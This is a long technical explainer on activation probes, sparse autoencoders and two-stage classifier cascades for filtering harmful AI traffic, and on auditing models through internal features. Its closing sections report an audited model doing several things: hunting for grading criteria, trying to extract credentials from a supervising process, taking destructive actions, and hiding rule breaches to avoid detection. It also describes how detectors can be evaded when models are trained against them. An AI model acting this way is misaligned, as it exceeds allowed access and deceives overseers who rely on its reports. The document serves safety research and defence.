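A low false positive rate on one set of harmless requests is weak evidence that a filter, such as those at Anthropic and Google, will rarely block harmless requests in live traffic. Schwarz's first probes blocked at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. This benchmark contains safe prompts with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, safe prompts about historical events, and unsafe prompts with similar words. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*,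 trained probes on XSTest, and their AUROC there was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than a text-only classifier's. On 2,474 prompts from other sources, their advantage was 0.03 to 0.20, and they flagged 29 to 42% of the prompts that sound harmful but aren't.

Tsatsos also tested whether a probe has to be retrained when a developer replaces the model. He applied probes trained on four base models to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's answers. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC never fell by more than 0.015. An operator could therefore reuse a probe after such an update, but it would probably raise the same false alarms.

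### A classification instruction after the user's text

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) of the security company Zenity changed the probe's input by following the user's message with a short instruction to classify it, for example as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activation at the instruction's last token. The software then discards the instruction, so it doesn't affect the model's answer. This adds little computation, because the model processes only 29 extra tokens.

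They tested the idea on 13 benchmarks of jailbreaks, hidden instructions and harmless chat, training the probe each time on all the benchmarks except the one being tested. The table gives the change in AUROC, in hundredths, compared with adding nothing, averaged over the nine benchmarks that contain malicious prompts.

| Text added after the user's message | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
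|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| An instruction to read carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| An instruction to classify as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| An instruction to classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

Asking for a classification improved detection in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and benchmark. The gains were largest where the probe had been weakest. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the AUROC in Llama rose from 0.81 to 0.91. Qwen gained little, probably because its average was already about 0.95.

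The labels A and B worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign" in Llama and Gemma, although they contain no information about what to look for. The improvement in ranking must therefore come mainly from asking the model to classify at all. In Gemma, the instruction seems to have made the difference between malicious and benign prompts more consistent across datasets. A probe trained on some sources and tested on another had an AUROC of 0.74 without the instruction and 0.93 with it. Naming the real classes helped at a false positive rate of 1%, but David and Fomin call that measurement noisy.

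These results show that a probe can generalise better to unfamiliar attacks, which is encouraging for filters. They don't contradict Schwarz, because David and Fomin ranked all malicious prompts against one shared pool of benign ones, not against harmless requests on the same topics. A probe that reacts to dangerous topics could therefore still score well. David and Fomin also don't claim that their probe detects true harmfulness. Someone would have to test the instruction on matched pairs to learn whether it helps the historian.

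### SAE features compared with trained probes

An SAE might be another way to separate intent from topic. If it has a few features for harmful intent, a classifier that uses only those should be less likely to pick up misleading patterns than a probe on the whole activation. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this idea on Gemma 2 9B.

The researchers labelled requests by whether the user wanted something harmful, and a request kept its label even if a jailbreak made the model comply. They also included harmless prompts that contain harmful text, such as an instruction to count the words in a dangerous request. The final test used new datasets, new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks of this kind.

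An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on new data. The best single SAE feature was much worse and couldn't fit the training examples. Classifiers that combined about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar data but clearly worse on new data, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

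This is partly because the SAE loses relevant information. When the team trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, the AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on new data. The team suggested that harmful intent may also not be a combination of a few simple concepts, and that the dictionary may represent misleading patterns just as well as real ones. They couldn't tell which reason matters most, but the results contributed to their decision to give SAE research a lower priority.

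Training data is the most likely reason the linear probe scored 0.999 while the probes in Schwarz's test scored 0.70 to 0.86. The DeepMind probe's training data included harmless prompts full of dangerous text, whereas the harmless examples for Schwarz's first probes were all everyday instructions. The DeepMind test may also have been easier, because it is simpler to recognise an instruction to repeat a text in capitals as harmless than to tell a historian's question from one asked by someone planning harm.

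SAEs did no better across a wide range of other subjects. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared them with ordinary classifiers on 113 tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or the emotion in a tweet. For each task they chose the method that did best on validation data. This was an SAE classifier for only 14 tasks, and including SAEs among the options slightly lowered the average result. SAEs also gave no average advantage when examples were few, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example in language, SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression.

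Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI obtained a better result for SAEs in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They used GPT-4o activations to look for harassment and violence in 2,610 passages labelled by experts. Their SAE classifier, which used each feature's highest value anywhere in the passage, beat a linear probe that read only the last token. Reading every token helps because a passage may contain a threat in only one sentence. This advantage doesn't depend on an SAE, since Kantamneni and colleagues matched similar gains with ordinary probes that read many tokens.

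The SAE classifier was also less reliable on unfamiliar passages. Tillman and Mossing trained on English and tested on other languages, and trained on one format (conversations or single texts) and tested on the other. In two of the four comparisons, the SAE classifier generalised worse than a linear probe that was equally accurate on familiar data. They preferred to ask GPT-4o a question about the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and apply a linear probe at the end of the question. David and Fomin later studied a version of this instruction. The method needed the fewest labelled examples and generalised at least as well as the plain probe in all four comparisons.

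Detecting violence in a passage is closer to recognising a topic than to judging intent. Tillman and Mossing mention that a much smaller model trained for moderation matched or slightly exceeded their best methods, so a developer with plenty of labelled data may not need activations for this task.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that SAEs and linear probes are both the wrong tool when familiar concepts appear in a new combination. In its toy example with three concepts, the training data pairs the first with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. Even an SAE trained with the correct answers failed to reconstruct the missing combination. Sparse coding succeeded by searching, for each activation, for the few dictionary entries that best explain it, whereas an SAE uses a fixed encoder. A filter faces a similar problem when a request with harmful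 intent involves a topic that was always harmless in its training data, but a toy example doesn't show that sparse coding would work in a real model.

The DeepMind team found SAEs more useful for checking the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before training, which probably also helped the linear probe to generalise. Without that check, a probe might have classified both the historian's question and a request for help with an attack as harmless because they ended in question marks.

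## Filtering live traffic with activation probes

Harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic, so a filter that usually distinguishes the historian from the attacker can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges (each a request and the model's reply) are harmful. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 95 harmful exchanges and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. With the same recall and a 0.05% false positive rate, it flags about 500 harmless exchanges, and roughly one flag in six is correct.

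If every alarm blocked an answer, the first of these detectors would block almost 10,000 harmless requests to stop 95 harmful ones. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers recall, which fell from 37% to 14% in the earlier simulation with two bell curves. A deception filter would have the same problem, and the recall of deception probes at strict thresholds is uncertain.

### Why filters have two stages

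A cascade eases this trade-off. Suppose a detector that uses little compute flags 98 of the 100 harmful exchanges and 5% of the harmless ones, about 50,000 in all. A second detector that uses more compute then checks only these, and flags 95 of the 98 harmful exchanges and 1% of the harmless ones. Together they have a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% × 1% = 0.05%, far lower than either detector's rate alone.

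The second, more compute-intensive detector has to achieve its 1% false positive rate on exchanges that the first detector flagged. These will include many questions from historians, chemists and security engineers and few requests for recipes, so a classifier with a false positive rate of 1% on ordinary chat may do much worse here. The second detector also never receives the two harmful exchanges that the first one missed. The first detector therefore needs a low threshold, which is acceptable because its false alarms only use some extra computation.

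If the cheap detector costs $c_1$ per exchange, the expensive one costs $c_2$, and a share $f$ of the traffic goes to the expensive one, the average cost is

$$c_1 + f c_2.$$

If the first detector uses almost no compute and passes 5% of traffic to a more compute-intensive one, the cascade uses about a twentieth of the compute needed to run the second detector on all traffic.

### Anthropic's filters for weapons

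Anthropic's filters for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons developed into such a cascade. In the first version, Constitutional Classifiers (2025), one language model checked the request and another checked the reply. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules on what is allowed. The rules permit help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most strictly controlled chemicals. According to Anthropic, these classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

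*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic replaced its original pair of classifiers. Anthropic first used a single classifier for the whole exchange, because a reply that looks harmless alone may be dangerous as the answer to a particular request. This classifier used 50% more compute than the original pair. Anthropic then put a smaller classifier in front, which used about a third as much compute and passed about 10% of the traffic to the larger one.

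If checking everything with the larger classifier takes 1 unit of compute, this cascade takes 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 units. The smaller classifier accounts for 77% of that, so any large saving had to come from replacing it, and a probe was the obvious candidate. For a model with $L$ layers and activations of $d$ entries, a linear probe on all layers needs about $2Ld$ operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each entry. With 40 layers and 4,000 entries, that is 320,000 operations. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 25,000 times as many.

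### Scoring a reply while the model writes it

Anthropic's probe produces a score at every token, so the system can stop a reply partway through. At token $t$, it joins the activations from all layers into one long vector $\psi_t$ and computes

$$z_t = w \cdot \psi_t + b.$$

A single odd token could set off a false alarm, so during training Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over a sliding window of the last $M = 16$ tokens:

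$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

Suppose fifteen tokens score −2 and the next scores 8. The last token alone would give a 0.9997 probability of harm, but the average of all sixteen scores is about −1.4, which gives 0.20. Sixteen tokens in a row that each score 2 give 0.88, so steady moderate evidence counts for more than one spike. In live use, the system mixes each new score into a running average instead, so it stores only one number.

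The training labels cause another problem because they apply to whole exchanges. If a harmful and a harmless exchange begin with the same sentences, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 over that shared beginning, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give more weight to tokens that the probe currently rates as harmful:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \omega_t\, \ell\left(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\right), \qquad \omega_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}},$$

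where $\ell$ is the usual loss of logistic regression. The constant $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate.

For example, if an exchange has three positions with averaged scores of −4, −4 and 2, their weights are about 0.002, 0.002 and 0.995. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is 0.15. An unweighted average would give 2.72, almost all of it from scoring the first two positions as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is 2.12 and the unweighted loss is 0.72. The heavier penalty makes sense because one confident false alarm is enough to cut off the reply.

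The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about weapons. They set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. With the probe on Claude Sonnet 4, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, slightly more than with a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The probe did worse without the sliding window, without the weighted loss or with fewer layers.

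The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifier did, which is expected if it partly tracks topic instead of intent. But the two made different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. The researchers chose the best weighting on the test data, which slightly inflates the measured gain, though equal weights did nearly as well.

### The complete system and its results

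In the final system, the probe scores all exchanges and passes suspicious ones to a text classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The decision depends on both scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Suppose the threshold is 0 and the probe's score is 3. If the classifier's score is −3, the combined score is 0.30 and the system blocks the reply. If the classifier's score is −4, the combined score is −0.15 and the reply continues. The classifier can therefore override the probe, but only if its score is negative enough.

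In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, in which a filter processes real traffic and records what it would have done but does not act, so its mistakes don't affect users. The probe forwarded 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the relative compute falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, which matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Compared with their single classifier for the whole exchange, the reduction is more than fortyfold. Anthropic estimates that the filter would add about 1% to the compute used by Claude Opus 4.

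The table compares the four designs. A "serious weakness" means an attack method that produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computation, relative to the first version | Serious weaknesses found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
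| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and easy to explain, but the improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% from its 2025 study, an 87% reduction. But in the newer comparison, the original design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The designs also protected different Claude models, so some of the differences in refusals may come from differences in traffic.

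The shadow deployment doesn't measure recall. In the opening example, a filter with 95% recall misses five harmful exchanges among almost a million unflagged ones. A reviewer would have to read about 200,000 unflagged exchanges to find one that is harmful. Developers therefore estimate recall by paying people to attack the system. Anthropic offered up to $35,000. In over 1,700 hours of testing, participants found one serious weakness and no method that worked on all eight questions.

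That result is encouraging, but it is based on very few events. If the final design were as weak as the original, testers would find 3.7 serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still find at most one about 12% of the time. The data can't show whether the final design is stronger than the two intermediate ones. Determined attackers remain a problem for all filters of this kind.

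### Google's probes for very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose this subject partly because harmful requests are hard to distinguish from those of programmers and security staff. The probes read activations from one middle layer, and only for the user's input, which can include earlier turns of a conversation. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, such as the code of several large programs, and a harmful request may take up only a tiny part of such a prompt.

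A probe that averages its scores over all tokens fails when a long prompt contains a short harmful request. Suppose the request has 100 tokens that each score 5, and the surrounding code has 900,000 tokens that each score −1. The average is −0.9993, compared with −1 for the code alone. In the tests, an averaging linear probe missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks in long prompts.

The researchers' first solution, MultiMax, keeps only the highest scores. A small neural network transforms the activation at each token $j$ into a vector $y_j$. The probe then has $H$ scoring vectors, called heads, and adds up the highest score that each one gives anywhere in the prompt:

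$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j \left(v_h \cdot y_j\right).$$

With one head and the scores in the example, the result is 5 no matter how much code surrounds the request. But a longer prompt also contains more harmless tokens that could score high by accident. If one harmless token in a million exceeded the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt would cause one 59% of the time.

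For further experiments, the researchers selected a compromise that averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. Within each window ending at token $t$, it weights the token scores $v_j$ by learned weights $\alpha_j$:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}, \qquad f = \max_t \bar v_t.$$

This serves the same purpose as Anthropic's sliding window. A single odd token usually has less influence, while a harmful request of 100 tokens fills many windows.

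Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds on separate data by minimising a weighted average of the errors. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless questions about security. The table shows the resulting error rates on new data for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text monitor.

| Error | Average of all tokens | MultiMax | Highest window average | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
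|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 7.8% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless short security questions flagged | 11.4% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 30.5% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

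The window probe comes close to Gemini's accuracy at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. According to the paper's text, a variant of the probe outperforms all the language models tested, but in the main results its overall error is 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The probe is clearly better than Flash on harmless security questions but clearly worse on attacks that develop over several turns.

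The researchers trained their probes only on short prompts. Training an older type of probe directly on long ones worked about as well, but the training cost 22 times as much because the activations didn't fit into the processors' memory. The choice of design mattered far more than the random starting point for training. The researchers trained each design from 100 starting points, and picking the best result usually helped only slightly. An automated search through about 2,500 designs found ones similar to MultiMax.

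None of these classifiers is accurate enough to block requests across all traffic on its own. A false positive rate of 0.7% on ordinary short prompts means 7,000 false alarms per million, 14 times as many as at Anthropic's rate of 0.05%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Google, because the ordinary prompts in this test were all about coding, where a filter for cyberattacks is most likely to make mistakes.

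### A cascade with two thresholds

Google's researchers also combined their probe with a language model. A prompt with a probe score of at most $\tau_1$ passes, one with a score of at least $\tau_2$ counts as an attack, and Gemini classifies only those in between. A very high probe score is therefore enough to flag a prompt, whereas the probe in Anthropic's cascade can't block anything without the text classifier. Relying on the probe alone saves computation, but nothing corrects the error when a harmless prompt gets a very high score.

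When the probe passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone. Passing on more prompts eventually increased the error, which suggests that the probe is more reliable than Flash when the probe's score is extreme. Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade with a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, the uncertainty ranges of most settings overlap, and the researchers compared the settings on the test data, so the best setting may differ on other data.

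Google has since deployed probes for cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the deployment. The error rates in the table come from the research experiments and may differ from the deployed filter's.

### What happens after an alarm

An operator can respond to an alarm by blocking the answer, escalating the exchange to another detector or recording it for later review. Blocking prevents harm immediately, but every false alarm deprives a user of an answer. Escalation takes only computation and a little time. Recording doesn't disturb the user and is useful for finding patterns across many conversations, but it comes too late if a single answer could help someone build a weapon.

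Acting on a detector's alarms can also do harm, even when the detector is accurate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites evidence that a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 can reduce success rates once its alarms trigger interventions.

Anthropic added another option with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When the filter for cyberattacks is triggered, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. SC Media reports that this filter also has two stages, a check of the model's activations and then a classifier that makes the final decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model lists further classifiers for biology and chemistry, for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and for work that would speed up the development of frontier AI. It describes them as detecting topics, so they probably affect many users with harmless aims. Switching models makes this more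 tolerable because those users still get an answer.

The filter for Claude Opus 5, released in July, uses a probe on all traffic and then a text classifier, and combines their scores. Anthropic gave long tasks by software agents extra weight in the training data because such tasks could enable widespread abuse. It also let Opus 5 look for security holes in source code, which the Fable 5 filter had blocked, so that customers could make their own programs safer.

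When the filter blocks a security engineer, the reason may therefore be Anthropic's policy and not a classifier mistake. The September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 makes this distinction explicitly. Anthropic says the new filter has fewer false positives than the original Fable 5 filter, but it counts only blocked uses that the classifier wasn't meant to block. The policy includes a wide safety margin that blocks some harmless work, so a filter with a low false positive rate can still refuse many harmless requests.

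Verified information about users can reduce these refusals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered qualifying security professionals three levels of access since October 2026, with classifiers that block less. Schwarz recommended this kind of check.

### Reading the request or the reply

A filter on the request can act before the model writes anything, and it makes only one decision per request. But it has to predict from the request alone whether the answer would be harmful, so it will flag some requests that the model would have refused anyway, and it may pass an ambiguous request that leads to a dangerous answer.

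A filter on the reply directly checks the text the user receives. But it has to keep scoring as the text appears, and the user may have read part of the answer before the evidence is clear. Anthropic's system scores the request first, then updates the score as the model writes. Kramár and colleagues leave probes on the model's output for future work.

### When the model changes

A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations, so the developer has to recheck the probe whenever the model changes. Tsatsos found that probes kept almost the same AUROC on successors of the model they were trained on. The old threshold may still stop working, because an update could raise all the scores without changing their order, which would leave the AUROC the same.

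Suppose the scores of harmless exchanges follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 3.29 gives a false positive rate of 0.05%. If an update raises every score by 0.5, the rate rises to 0.26%, about five times as many false alarms, while the AUROC stays the same. An operator can notice this quickly in a shadow deployment, because almost all live traffic is harmless, so the share of flagged exchanges is close to the false positive rate. Detecting a fall in recall is much harder and requires new tests with harmful requests.

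Retraining a linear probe takes fewer resources by comparison. Cunningham and colleagues needed about a quarter of the examples they had prepared for their classifiers, and adding more did not help. They recomputed the activations during training instead of storing them, because moving stored activations between kinds of memory would have taken longer. This also let them train several versions of the probe at once. They recommend testing the complete system after such changes, since a fault in the surrounding software can make even a perfect classifier useless.

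### A filter for personal data

Some companies run probes on a separate model, so the probes don't need retraining when the main model changes. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a filter at the Japanese technology company Rakuten that detects personal data in messages to its AI agents. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, built the filter with Rakuten. The filter runs each message through Llama 3.1 8B alongside the model that writes the answer. A probe on Llama's activations then classifies each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or none of these. Rakuten can then remove the personal data before processing the message further.

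The priorities differ from those of a weapons filter. Rakuten wanted very high recall because a missed address would expose a customer's data, while a false alarm may only remove a harmless word. The filter splits messages into pieces of at most 128 tokens, which avoids the problem of long prompts.

To protect customers' privacy, Goodfire trained its probes only on synthetic messages and then tested them on real ones. Probes on SAE features lost less recall than probes on ordinary activations, and Rakuten deployed the SAE version. Kantamneni and colleagues and the DeepMind team found the opposite. Goodfire suggests possible reasons: synthetic and real messages may differ more than the training and test data in those studies, much of the text is Japanese, the SAE's dictionary is smaller, and the probe classifies individual tokens instead of whole texts. On English text alone, the SAE probes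 had no advantage.

Goodfire also compared the SAE probe with language models asked to find the personal data. It used the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged items that are correct. The probe scored 96%, while the same Llama model scored 51% when asked. Larger models such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1 performed about as well as the probe but cost 10 to 500 times as much.

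The probe does less well against a classifier trained for the task. Goodfire fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model than Llama, and it exactly identified as many pieces of personal data as the probe did and at least partly identified more. Rakuten also has to pay to run Llama for its probe, whereas Anthropic and Google use activations that their models compute anyway. For one fixed task, the fine-tuned classifier may well be the better choice. Probes become more attractive when a company needs many filters, because each additional probe on the same activations takes almost no extra computation and leaves the existing ones unchanged.

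## Auditing models with internal features

An audit is a search of a model or its training record, with people reviewing the results. It is slower than a filter, which has to classify every message while the user waits. The paired CV tests for hiring bias are audits in this sense, though they don't need activations.

False alarms matter much less in an audit than in a filter. Suppose a developer has 100,000 transcripts from training, 50 of which contain the same problem, and a feature flags 1% of the unproblematic transcripts but only 10% of the problematic ones. That gives about 1,000 false flags and 5 correct ones, which would make a filter useless. In an audit, though, one confirmed example is enough to start looking for the cause, and the chance of flagging at least one of the 50 is $1 - 0.9^{50}$, or 99.5%, if the detections are independent. This doesn't help when a problem occurs only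 once, or when the feature doesn't activate during the misconduct, as happens with many features labelled as deception.

Reviewing audit results needs people as well as software. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's behavioural audit, which looks only at what a model writes and does. They prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations, but its summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The averages hid a few incriminating conversations. Within two hours, a researcher correctly judged which of the five models were saboteurs, mainly by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

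### Screening the training of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic first used SAE features for a large audit of this kind on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners in April 2026. In the system card, its report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, Anthropic describes the procedure:

1. Researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.
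2. Software wrote pairs of contrasting texts for a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). The researchers used the pairs to find matching SAE features, and added others that had stood out in individual transcripts.
3. They regularly sampled transcripts from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and recorded the highest activation of each feature in each transcript.
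4. They flagged a transcript if this value was in the 99th percentile of a reference set.
5. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The pipeline dropped clusters in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction.
6. The researchers filtered the rest for notable or concerning behaviour and read the worst clusters themselves.

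The threshold flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each feature, whether or not anything is wrong. The fifth step is meant to remove false alarms, such as a novel about a liar. Claude reads the text to determine the context, so the feature only has to flag the transcript. But Claude might discard a cluster that contains real misconduct. Anthropic does not report how many transcripts the pipeline flagged, how many of the flags were useful or how many problems it missed, so the evidence that the pipeline works consists of examples.

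In one example, Mythos Preview searched the file system for anything related to how its task would be scored and eventually found the grading criteria. A "strategic manipulation" feature was active during the search. In another, the model was supposed to work in a web browser but treated its tools as inadequate and opened another program to run system commands. Features for snooping and for bypassing security were active.

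The third example is less obvious from the text. The model had to delete some files, but a bug in the training task had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. While it considered this, a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. The workaround produced a valid solution, and a text monitor might have passed it as sensible. Anthropic is concerned that training on such an episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it internally represents as moral ones, and that this lesson could spread to other situations. This concern depends on the feature's label being right, but the missing tool needed fixing either way, and a person could confirm that it was missing without trusting the label.

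### Why the features stayed out of training

Anthropic fixed some of the problems that the pipeline found, but it never used feature activations as a direct training signal. Training against a detector can make the detector unreliable. If training had penalised the model whenever the "strategic manipulation" feature was active, the model could have avoided the penalty by no longer searching for grading criteria, or by searching for them while representing the search as routine file management. The feature would be inactive in both cases, so an auditor could no longer tell them apart using the feature.

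Repairing a faulty task doesn't have this effect. A model with a deletion tool doesn't need to empty the files, and nothing rewards it for keeping a feature inactive. Some indirect pressure remains, because developers who keep adjusting the training until the flags disappear may end up with a model whose misconduct the features don't detect. That pressure is much weaker than a penalty applied at every training step.

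### When strengthening a feature stops the act

Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that a penalty could also remove something useful. A user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the signing credentials. When it reported this, the user objected that it had managed before. The model then searched the system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the process supervising it. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active at several points and peaked when the model suggested tools for reading that memory.

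Researchers reran the transcript while steering along this feature. Moderate strengthening greatly reduced the searching, although one would expect it to produce more, and the model often called the task unsafe and refused to go on. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but in that case the model never considered searching and tried to do the task by ordinary means. In some other transcripts, moderate strengthening made the misconduct more likely, and only stronger steering led to refusal.

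Anthropic suggests that these features represent both the act and disapproval of it, so that weak steering evokes the act and strong steering triggers the disapproval. Emotion vectors are directions derived from stories about characters who feel a particular emotion. The ten most similar to the risky-code feature all represent unpleasant, agitated emotions such as disgust and rage. The highest similarity was only 0.13, however, so the refusals are better evidence for this explanation than the emotion vectors are.

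The feature may therefore be highly active just as easily when the model refuses to do something harmful as when it does it, so an auditor has to read what the model did. Training that penalised the feature might remove the model's disapproval of harmful behaviour without stopping the behaviour.

The researchers also tested emotion vectors on real coding sessions. They cut off each session just before the model did something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and let it continue under steering. Surprisingly, steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" reduced deliberation and increased destructive actions. Steering towards frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did persona vectors for traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious". Without steering, positive emotion vectors were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless ones, so an auditor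 who looked only for signs of anger or malice would have missed this pattern.

The researchers had less success explaining how training changed the model's behaviour. Cheating on tasks and overeagerness became more common during post-training, but the researchers could not trace the increase to particular features. In some cases a simple text search of the training data worked better, because it found examples that directly rewarded the behaviour.

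### Translating activations into sentences

An SAE can describe an activation only with the features in its dictionary. Anthropic therefore also used activation verbalizers, language models that turn one activation into a short description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how they train one. They start with two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ in place of a word and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor, which keeps only the earlier layers, receives the description and computes an activation $\hat h(z)$ from it. Training adjusts both to minimise the average of

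$$\lVert h - \hat h(z) \rVert^2.$$

The copies have never had to process an activation as if it were a word, and at first the verbalizer writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin by training the pair on summaries of texts. They measure success by the share of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h(z) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean activation. This share was 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

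This objective doesn't require the description to be true. Suppose the mean activation is (0, 0), the first entry represents a royal dynasty and the second represents which of its kings a text mentions. If a text has the activation (3, 0.5), a description with the right dynasty but the wrong king might lead to the reconstruction (3, −0.5). The squared error is 1, compared with 9.25 for guessing the mean, so the description still explains 89% of the variance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that verbalizers often make this kind of error, getting the theme right but inventing the details. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers looked for repeated themes in the descriptions.

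The researchers independently confirmed at least one of the method's findings. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was really a native speaker of that language. The researchers then checked the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English while their replies were left in the original language.

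### Cover-ups and graders

In a few sessions with early versions of Mythos Preview, the model broke a rule and then hid it. In one, its instructions forbade it to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying feature was active when it wrote the search, but this is only weak evidence of an accident, because an SAE doesn't have a feature for everything. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became active after the answer appeared. The model submitted the leaked value without disclosing the leak and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion.

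The model revealed the cover-up in its written reasoning, where it wrote that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The internal evidence mattered more in another case, where the model inserted code into a configuration file to gain permissions it wasn't supposed to have, and designed the code to disable itself afterwards. It explained in a comment that this would keep later comparisons of the file clean, which is technically plausible. But features for strategic manipulation were active as it ran the clean-up commands, and the verbalizer described the commands as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic did not observe such cover-ups in the final version.

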